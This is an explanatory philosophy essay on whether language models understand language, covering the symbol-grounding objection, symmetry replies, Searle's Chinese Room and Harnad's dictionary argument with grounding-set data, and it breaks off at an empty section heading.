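# Do language models understand what they say? The symbol-grounding objection and the reply that people may be no different

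## What is being asked, and the two arguments in outline

Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether they understand the text they produce. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that her bread came out dense and asks what went wrong. The chatbot replies that the dough probably needed longer to rise, asks how warm her kitchen was, and advises her to let the dough double in size next time. One onlooker says that the chatbot understood her problem, while another says that it has never touched dough or stood in a cold kitchen and has only learned which words tend to follow which.

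*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts both reactions as errors. It says the first onlooker wrongly takes fluent text to come from a subject with stable beliefs and feelings, and the second wrongly treats word prediction and the lack of a body as proof that no meaning is present. Still, there is an argument for each reaction. The doubter's argument is the symbol-grounding objection, which holds that symbols linked only to other symbols have no meaning in themselves, so a system confined to them understands nothing. Defenders often answer by asking whether people would pass the same test, which can be called the symmetry reply.

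### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, and then adjusts that vector layer by layer, based on the tokens around it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the adjustment lets the vector for "it" include information from "class".

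At the end of this process, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is −log P(actual token | all the tokens before it), which is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, then repeats the process on more text, often trillions of words. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors.

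The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given the complaint about dense bread, it might well continue with a second baker's complaint, as on a web forum. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. People then rank alternative replies, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the preferred kind more likely. Leading models then get more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. This teaches them to write out intermediate steps before answering.

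Leading models in 2026 also train on images and use tools such as web search and code execution, so "text only" describes the classic argument better than it describes current systems. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a model that deletes a file, then cannot open it, and so gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They add that such feedback still reaches the model mostly as text, and changes the weights only if developers later train on records of the episode.

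### Four questions that run together

"Does the chatbot understand?" can stand for several questions. The word "dough" on the woman's screen means something to her, and would mean the same in a cookbook. The words in a cookbook have derived meaning, which they have only because readers give it to them. A doubter can accept that a chatbot's output has derived meaning too. The dispute is over intrinsic meaning, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, define as meaning that a system's representations and outputs have independently of how outsiders interpret them. A person's spoken word is itself only a noise, and on a common view it gets its meaning from the thought behind it.

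The question is then whether any of a language model's internal states are about anything. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for, and referential grounding is whatever connects an internal state to the thing it represents. Correlation is too weak a connection, because a state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the response represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function. On their view, the response is for detecting flies because evolution preserved it for that purpose, so a response to a bee is an error. In a language model, training would have to give internal states their functions, as evolution did for the frog.

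Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have grounded internal states, but they expressly decline to conclude that those models understand anything. They think grounded states may be a step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes two kinds of understanding. A system shows functional understanding when it extends what it has learned to new cases and reasons over several steps. Human-like, experiential understanding would require a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state. The chatbot could have a good deal of functional understanding of bread and no experiential understanding of it. Someone who thinks that understanding bread requires having been hungry will not count the functional kind as understanding, and test scores will not settle that disagreement.

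The final question is whether the system is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that system. Some philosophers and scientists hold that only living, metabolising things can be conscious. They can still accept that a machine's internal states carry information about the world and guide its answers.

Two of the best-known arguments address different questions. John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is about whether a system understands, while Stevan Harnad's Chinese dictionary (1990) is about whether a system's symbols mean anything, regardless of what the system understands.

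### The symbol-grounding objection

Laid out in steps, and applied to a model trained on text, the objection runs as follows.

1. A language model's only contact with the world is text, and what reaches it of that text is form: the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes.
2. Relations among forms, however many of them a system learns, do not connect any form to the thing it refers to.
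3. If nothing connects a state to a thing in the world except the reading that outsiders give it, the state has no intrinsic meaning.
4. So a language model's words and internal states have no intrinsic meaning.
5. A system understands a language only if its words or internal states have intrinsic meaning.
6. So a language model does not understand what it says.

Philosophers first used this reasoning against programs that manipulated symbols by hand-written rules. Those symbols were mostly arbitrary labels, whereas a vector's position reflects how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that this difference alone doesn't solve the problem, since the nearness of "dough" to "yeast" is still a relation between two words. They think some models avoid the problem through training on human feedback, which can reward answers for being true and so ties internal states to a standard outside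 language.

Developers now train models on pictures as well as text, so the claim that text is a model's only contact with the world looks like the easiest one to attack. But pictures may help less than they seem to. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that linking a word to a stored image connects one representation to another, and leaves open what connects the image to the thing it depicts. They conclude that neither images nor bodies are necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

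Other critics deny that text is bare form. People produced it while talking about real things, and a model may inherit the words' connections to those things if externalists are right that what a word refers to depends partly on history and surroundings. Still others deny that learning only relations among words would leave a model without meaning, because they think a word's meaning largely consists in its conceptual role, its place in a web of inferences and associations. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller recently tried to defend the objection on both points with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns a language by listening in on a telegraph cable.

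### Three forms of the symmetry reply

We accept that other people know what "Paris" refers to without inspecting their minds. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, observes that we credit other speakers with reference because of what they do in public: they answer questions, draw distinctions, accept corrections and stay on topic. Chatbots do much of this too, so on this version of the reply, the same evidence should count for them. Cappelen and Dever, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, go further and argue that if we are right to say a chatbot answered a question, we are also right to credit it with the beliefs and intentions that answering requires.

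If this argument is sound, it gives us a reason to believe that the chatbot understands, but other evidence can outweigh that reason. We can learn a lot from people's behaviour partly because we know so much else about them, including that they learned to talk about bread while eating it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model's correct answer may come from a test question that was in its training data, or from a shortcut that happens to work. They therefore look beyond behaviour to what information the model's internal activity encodes and whether the model uses it to produce the answer. Demanding this of machines and never of people is a double standard. It seems fair when there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as leaked test questions, and much less fair when there is none. Rhee does not put language models on a par with people, and allows them at most a derivative kind of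 reference that they take over from human language.

Another version of the reply questions the critic's standard, on the grounds that people would also fail the test that the model failed. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argues that the ability to make explicit judgements of grammar can hardly be a condition of using language, because children use language in sophisticated ways without it. Adults are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and in 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models.

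The comparison between people and models has to hold in degree as well as in kind. In their textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, a leading model of the previous year, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. Expectations also affect how people read, which is why they miss typing errors in predictable sentences, but Van Duijn and colleagues judge the gap too large for a system with a robust grasp of the task. Later models that reason in steps do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

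If people also fail the critic's test, then either the test does not measure understanding or people do not understand what they say. Most readers will reject the test, but a critic who is convinced that it captures what understanding requires can keep it and conclude that nobody understands. Neither conclusion shows that language models understand.

The remaining version of the reply is about mechanism. Critics complain that a chatbot only predicts the next word, and the reply is that people also anticipate how sentences will end and build new ones from phrases they have heard. The modest form of this claim, that prediction does not rule out understanding, looks right. Millière and Buckner call the contrary inference, from prediction to a lack of understanding, the "redescription fallacy". Anyone who draws it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system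 does, and overlooks the later stages of training. Similarly, natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, but it does not follow that reproducing is all that organisms do.

The ambitious version is that brains and language models work in the same way in every respect that matters. If true, it would prove more than either of the other versions, because the machine would then have whatever makes a person understand. But it has the least support. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss tests of whether a reader can track what a character in a story falsely believes. Models need several orders of magnitude more language than children do before they begin to pass these tests, so equal scores are poor evidence that models and children are doing the same computation.

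### How opinion divides

The NLP Community Metasurvey polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. It asked whether some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense" (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*). Of the 327 respondents, leaving aside the few who took no side, 51% agreed. On average, respondents guessed that 49% would agree, which was close to the actual result. Agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images or sensor data. It also varied by gender and region, with 58% of men and 37% of women agreeing, and 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% in Europe.

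The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined, and many respondents complained that this made the question harder to answer. The statement also concerns what some model could do, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything.

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% marked language understanding as something that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change since the even split in a 2022 survey. That inference is weak, because the earlier survey asked about possible models and this one about existing systems. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks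 systems have an ability, since 47% of the same respondents did not mark embodiment as lacking, although a chatbot has no body. Only 29% agreed with the broader claim that current systems are intelligent. About 56% of students agreed, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Both surveys predate the leading models of 2026, and van Duijn and colleagues (2026) still describe the field as "deeply divided" over understanding.

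Experts are closer to agreement on consciousness, but the public seems to disagree with them. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They also cite a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. Those who used it more often tended to attribute more.

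## The Chinese Room: following rules without understanding

The argument over whether a program can understand language is much older than chatbots. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University wrote programs that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although that detail isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in a restaurant.

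In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used these programs as his example in attacking a view he called "strong AI". On this view, a computer with the right program literally understands the stories, and the program also explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

### The room and the English stories

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and could not tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third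 a set of questions. They call his responses answers and the English rules a program.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The English stories serve as a control, since the man is the same and his answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English. Searle concludes that good answers and a program that produces them are not enough for understanding.

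The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to three lines, roughly as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle argues against the claim that running the right program is sufficient for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he holds that the brain is a machine, and that an artificial one might think if it had the same causal powers. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but says the computer has none. In 1984 he gave a more general version of the argument. Its premises are that programs consist only of syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form), that minds have semantics (contents that mean something), and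 that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The Chinese Room is meant to support the last premise, which is close to the symbol-grounding objection's premise about relations among forms.

### Could the system understand what the man does not?

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, even though the man does not. He is only one part of the system, as a processor is only one part of a computer. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still have no idea that the stories are about hamburgers.

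This answer relies on the principle that if a person does not understand something, no part of the person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains solve difficult equations when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. Ned Block and David Cole similarly argue that a man who memorised the program would be something like two minds in one head. Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not describe Searle's height, breakfast or politics. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand is not evidence about that other mind.

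Searle considers a version of this in which the man contains an English subsystem and a Chinese one. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that by such a loose standard his stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

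Searle is right that the systems reply gives no reason to think that the system understands. But to refute strong AI, he needs to show that the system does not understand. The man's report about himself doesn't establish this, either before or after he memorises the rules. The stomach is a weak comparison, since no stomach can answer questions about a story, and a defender of the systems reply can say that understanding requires a much richer organisation than digestion has.

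### Size, speed and the luminous room

Many people still find it absurd that a man and some paper could together understand Chinese. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing it with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter dismissed the argument as a "religious diatribe against AI", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. One way to test an intuition pump is to change its details and see whether the intuition survives.

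The room's size and speed are useful details to change. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications for every token it produces. If the man did one multiplication per second and never slept, he would need more than 3,000 years for a single token. Our feeling that "a man with some paper" cannot understand Chinese is based on a scene we can picture, but nobody can picture a calculation this large.

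Dennett went further and argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly to deal with changes around it is not intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right about understanding, but the room's slowness could still explain why our intuitions about it are unreliable.

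Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in 1990 with the "luminous room". Someone waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that James Clerk Maxwell was wrong to say that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is mistaken, because a magnet waved by hand makes waves that oscillate far too slowly for us to see. Likewise, a man shuffling symbols might be producing understanding, but so slowly that we fail to recognise it. The analogy weakens Searle's appeal to what is obvious. It supports strong AI less strongly, because physicists have a well-tested theory of why fast waves are visible and slow ones are not, while nobody has a comparable theory of how symbol processing becomes understanding. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they attributed this to the kind of program it runs and thought that brain-like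 networks might do better.

### Cameras, water pipes and neurons

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot that does something very much like seeing, moving and eating. Searle points out that this already gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some he sends out move the robot's arms, but he knows none of this and sees only more symbols.

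The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had tested only one kind of connection to the world, one that passes through a man who doesn't know what he is connecting. Its failure doesn't show that every kind would fail, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. Searle's answer also has the same problem as his answer to the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the giant robot smashed up Tokyo while Searle followed his instructions inside, we would not convict Searle, because the acts would not be his. By the same reasoning, the understanding might not be his either. Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, later developed his own account of how symbols could connect to things.

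The brain-simulator reply replaces Schank's scripts with a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. On this reply, if the speaker's brain understands Chinese, the copy must too. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two nerve cells). Chinese answers come out, but in Searle's view neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

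However, a simulation is sometimes the real thing. An artificial heart pumps blood. David Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is a real instance of it when being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Rain does not meet this condition, and the two sides disagree about whether understanding does. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to show what follows if it does not. He imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would go on talking exactly as before, and would still insist that you understood every word, but on Searle's view you would at some point stop meaning anything by what you said. Searle can accept this, but it is uncomfortable for him because his own argument rests on the man's report that he understands nothing.

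People often accuse Searle of reasoning that a whole cannot understand if its parts do not. That reasoning would prove that nobody understands anything, since, as the Churchlands wrote, no single neuron understands English although the whole brain does. Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) reports that Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland start from the same observation in their book *The Emergent Mind*. They argue that the mind emerges from neurons, none of which can think, and that language models rest on the same principles.

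The accusation is fair against the original room, where the man is a part of the system. It does not quite fit the version in which he memorises everything, because there Searle reasons from the whole man to a part of him. That step has its own problem, as the cricket ball shows. Either way, Searle needs a reason to treat brains differently from programs, and he says that brains have the right causal powers. He compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemistry. But he doesn't say what those powers are, and he calls it an empirical question whether other materials could have them. If we could walk around inside an enlarged brain, we would see chemicals crossing gaps between cells and nothing that looked like understanding. We still believe that brains understand, so failing to see understanding inside a computer is not good evidence that there is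 none.

### How do we know that other people understand?

According to the other minds reply, you know from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, or anything at all. If a computer behaves in the same way, you should credit it with understanding too, or else stop crediting other people with it.

Alan Turing had made this argument thirty years before Searle's article. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed a test in which an interviewer exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it actually felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Instead of arguing endlessly about this, he wrote,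 people adopt a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He expected most critics to accept his test rather than doubt the existence of other minds. Turing offered no theory of what thinking is. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he claimed only that passing the test would justify us in saying that a machine thinks.

Searle answered the reply in one short paragraph. He says the issue is what we attribute to other people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He argues that it cannot be just computation that produces the right output, because the man in the room has that without understanding. He adds that it is no answer "to feign anesthesia", meaning to pretend that we have no inner mental life.

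This is a good answer to anyone who thinks understanding is just the ability to pass such tests. It is much less effective against the same-evidence form of the symmetry reply, which holds that a good conversation is a reason to believe the speaker understands, whatever understanding turns out to be. Similarly, a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking they are the same thing.

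Searle accepts something like this. He says it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with mental states if it had a simulated brain and behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would change his mind on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. But the room shows at most that a program is not sufficient for understanding, and a thing can run a program and still understand, as Searle says people do. To rule out understanding in the robot, he needs the further claim that a computer has nothing relevant besides its program. Chalmers parodies this claim by arguing that recipes are syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A running computer, like a cake in an oven, is a physical thing, and its program affects what it can do.

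There is also a more ordinary reason to be cautious about chatbots. As Science and Culture puts it, a system that learned from the written record of human thinking will naturally produce text that sounds like thinking. Fluent talk about hamburgers is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a chatbot than it would be in a Martian who had never read a word of English. One can accept this argument about the weight of the evidence without accepting anything Searle says about programs.

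Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness* is a current defense of Turing's point. It repeats the psychologist B. F. Skinner's remark that the mystery around a thinking machine already surrounds a thinking man. The column adds that as chatting with a chatbot becomes more like chatting with a very patient human, we should assume that the chatbot's experience is similar to that human's. This goes further than Turing's convention, which concerns thinking. Turing said he did not mean to dismiss the mystery of consciousness.

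### What does the man lack?

Searle says that he knows what the English sentences mean but has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. This could be because he has nothing connecting the Chinese symbols to things such as hamburgers, or because he has no conscious sense of understanding them. We can't tell which from the English stories, because in English he has both the connection and the feeling.

Feeling that you understand something is clearly not enough for understanding it. Most people have felt sure they were following a lecture and then found that they could not explain any of it. It is harder to say whether the feeling, or some other conscious experience, is necessary. Searle came to think that it was, at least in the sense that a state with intrinsic meaning must be one that could become conscious. In 2010 he said the room showed that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness,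 a word that played little part in the original argument. The philosopher Terry Horgan also holds that genuine meaning requires inner states that feel like something to have. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* quotes a religious version of this idea from Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical. The Pope writes that AI systems have no experiences and "do not know from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

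A serious argument supports this view. Without any experience, a person would be a physical process that outsiders could interpret in different ways, much as they interpret ink in a book. A state has intrinsic meaning only if it means something to the one who has it, and it is hard to see how it could mean anything to someone who experiences nothing.

Dennett replied that Searle had confused meaning with awareness of meaning. A person in dreamless sleep still knows English. Searle's "could become conscious" is meant to allow for cases like this, but what the sleeper has at the time is a capacity stored in the brain. A defender of machines can ask why a stored capacity needs a connection to experience to be about something. We also credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first settling what they experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument from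 evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if an unconscious processor could behave exactly like a creature that understands, selection could not have favoured understanding. But brains may have had no unconscious way of producing the behaviour, in which case selection for the behaviour would have brought experience along with it.

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) argues at more length against the link to consciousness. The two-part essay relies on Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once and can be described completely from the outside. The first part, published on 30 September 2026, argues that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness,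 and that where they do, they depend on aspects of access consciousness that developers can replicate in current models. The claim for the second part is that today's models appear to have everything that genuine thought and understanding require. Masley does not argue that models have experiences, and allows that being a model might "feel" just like being dead.

Masley thinks that people resist this conclusion because they have a mistaken picture of their own minds, which he calls "folk-Cartesianism" after René Descartes. In this picture, a mind's abilities come as one package, held together by a conscious observer watching from inside. His earlier essay, *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, lists among the picture's elements the belief that we know our own inner experience with complete certainty. Searle relies on something similar when he says it is "quite obvious" that he understands no Chinese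 in the room. The philosopher Larry Hauser had already objected that someone can find it obvious that he does not understand when in fact he does. That is possible, but it explains this case poorly, since the man in the room could not pick out a hamburger if someone asked him for one in Chinese.

A follower of Searle could answer that Masley has changed the subject. The room's answers are perfect by design, so Searle granted from the start that behaviour of any quality might occur without experience. If "understanding" means the experience, no set of abilities will amount to it. Masley's best response is that people who say AI can't "really think" often go on to predict that it will never discover anything new, or will fail on cases it has not seen before. These are predictions about abilities. Saying that AI lacks conscious experience gives no reason to expect such failures, so anyone who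 does expect them is using "understanding" for something that a machine without experience could have.

### From rulebooks to trained networks

Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the room owes much of its persuasive force to an outdated picture of how AI works. In the room, an outsider writes all the rules in advance, and the symbols for "mountain" and "river" are related only by what the rules state. The man also can't tell whether a question is about geography or feelings. Nobody writes such a rulebook for a language model. In a trained network, related words have related internal states, and the network may follow a procedure that no programmer knew about. Kim cites a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock. It learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks patterns down into waves, though that method was neither in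 the training data nor built into the network.

In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, the journalist Robert Wright says that "no semantics" was arguably true of the AI Searle was assessing but is not true of today's models, which have a way of mapping words onto meanings. Kim is more careful, and says the changes do not show Searle's conclusion to be false. A thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat, and a network might likewise track relations among things without understanding them.

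Searle claimed that a person could follow whatever formal principles you put into a computer without understanding anything, so his reasoning was never limited to hand-written rules. Given enough time, the man in the room could do a language model's multiplications by hand. He could also carry out its training, adjusting billions of numbers according to a formula, without learning any Chinese. When the Churchlands proposed brain-like networks, Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of people who each do a small share of the work, and said that neither the individuals nor the group would understand. So if the original argument was sound, it applies to language models too.

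Training makes more of a difference to the systems reply. In 1980 its defenders could point to little in the room except paper and rules. The essay *Verbal parity* describes a "cognitive structure reply" and credits it to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. They hold that the room doesn't understand Chinese because it has no internal model of how things in the world relate to one another, and that it would understand if it used such a model to produce its answers. Researchers can investigate whether language models have such internal models by looking inside them. Downes (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarises a paper by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who find evidence that language models have internal features that work like concepts, represent the state of the world, and grasp principles that unify many facts. They also find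 that the models use many mechanisms in parallel, without the human preference for a single overriding principle.

If those findings hold up, the man is a misleading stand-in for the system he operates. He is conscious but doesn't represent what the Chinese symbols are about, whereas a language model might represent this without being conscious. His failure to understand Chinese would then reveal roughly as little about the system as a neuron's failure to understand a language reveals about the person. Searle could still insist that the model's representations are just more syntax, and that they are about hamburgers only because researchers interpret them that way.

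## The Chinese dictionary: can symbols get meaning from other symbols?

Ten years after Searle's article, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) where symbols could get their meaning. Suppose you have to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You look up a word and find characters you don't know, and looking those up leads only to more characters you don't know. Harnad compares this to a merry-go-round, because you keep going from symbol to symbol without ever reaching what any of them means.

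Harnad gives two versions of the dictionary case. In the hard version, you are learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists have done something like this with ancient scripts and secret codes, but Harnad says they succeed only because they already have a first language and know a lot about the world. In the version he thinks impossible, you are learning Chinese as a first language, so you have no other words to compare the characters with. He holds that any purely symbolic model of the mind is in this position.

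By "symbolic" he means something exact. A symbol system, in his definition, has eight features:

1. It has a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or holes in a tape.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules apply to tokens purely because of their shape, whatever they mean.
5. Applying the rules consists of combining and recombining tokens.
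6. Some tokens are basic.
7. Others are strings built from the basic ones.
8. Someone can systematically assign a meaning to the whole system and all its parts.

A thermostat does not qualify, because the rule it behaves as if it followed, "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", isn't written anywhere inside it. The eighth feature causes the problem, because a system can have it even if its tokens have only derived meaning.

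Harnad also held that neural networks are not symbol systems, because their patterns of connections do not break down and recombine according to a formal grammar. By that standard, a language model is not a symbol system, but the dictionary argument still applies to a model trained only on text, because it too starts with only relations among tokens.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's proposed solution starts with two things people can do when they see horses. They can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, and they can recognise an animal as a horse rather than a mule. He suggests that the mind does the first by comparing iconic representations, which are internal copies of the shapes that objects project onto our senses.

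Icons don't let us recognise a horse as a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Harnad proposes that we do this with categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from anything we might confuse with them. We learn most of these representations by trial and error, with feedback on our mistakes. He suggests that neural networks could do this learning.

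Symbols come last, when we attach a name such as "horse" to a categorical representation. We can then combine names into descriptions. If a girl has learned to recognise horses and stripes, and we tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she could identify a zebra the first time she saw one, because "zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad does not think that icons or feature detectors mean anything on their own, any more than the image in a camera does. A name doesn't either, until it can combine with other names into statements. Put together, he argues, these parts can have intrinsic meaning because the whole system can pick out, sort and describe the objects its symbols stand for, which no part can do alone. An outsider is then no longer free to interpret the symbols in some other way. He admits that this doesn't guarantee "subjective meaning", but thinks it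 is as close as we can get.

### How many words must come from outside?

The zebra example shows that not every word needs its own connection to the world. We can work out how many words need one by treating a dictionary as a network. Here is a dictionary of seven words, ignoring small words such as "very" and "after".

| Word | Definition | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| down | where you go when you fall | fall |
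| fall | go down | down |
| rain | water that falls | water, fall |
| water | what rain is | rain |
| wet | with water on it | water |
| soaked | very wet | wet |
| puddle | where water is after rain | water, rain |

A graph of these definitions has a dot for each word and an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. The arrows form two loops, one between "down" and "fall" and the other between "water" and "rain". If you know neither word in a loop, you can't learn either of them by looking it up. So you have to learn at least one word from each loop some other way, and since the loops share no words, you need at least two.

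Two words are also enough. Suppose someone has shown you water and things falling. You can then understand the definitions of "down", "rain" and "wet", and after those, "soaked" and "puddle". Any other choice of one word from each loop, such as "rain" and "down", works equally well, so this dictionary has four smallest sets.

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, did the same with real dictionaries. They call a word definable from a set of words U if every word in its definition is either in U or definable from U. U is a grounding set if every word outside it is definable from it or, equivalently, if U contains at least one word from every loop of definitions.

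They first removed every word that no definition uses, then every word that no remaining definition uses, and so on. In the toy dictionary this removes "soaked" and "puddle", then "wet". They call what is left the kernel. The smallest grounding set lies inside the kernel, but every known method for finding it requires an enormous search in the worst case.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
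|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, for learners | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman, for learners | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 (nearly smallest) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 (nearly smallest) |

In each case, at most about 1.5% of the words would be enough to define all the others. Kernel words also tend to be more common than the rest, and people learn them younger.

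These numbers are too low for a real learner. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word, left out grammatical words and ignored word order. Definitions are also imprecise. For example, "round red fruit" fits a cherry as well as an apple. The researchers think people almost certainly don't learn a grounding set first and then everything else from definitions. They expect people to keep mixing experience with explanation all their lives.

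Both sides of the dispute can use the result. Doubters can point out that the number is never zero, because a finite dictionary that defines every word it uses must contain a loop. Defenders can point out that the number is very small, so a little contact with the world might support a whole vocabulary, and that people also learn many of their words through other words.

The graphs show that the remaining words can't be learned from definitions, but not that they can only be learned through the senses. A language model's training text is also much richer than a dictionary. It contains "puddle" in many sentences about shoes, children and weather, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues distinguish between working out a word's meaning from context and being told its definition. Perhaps the way "water" is used across all this text is distinctive enough that the word could only refer to water.

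### Swapping the references around

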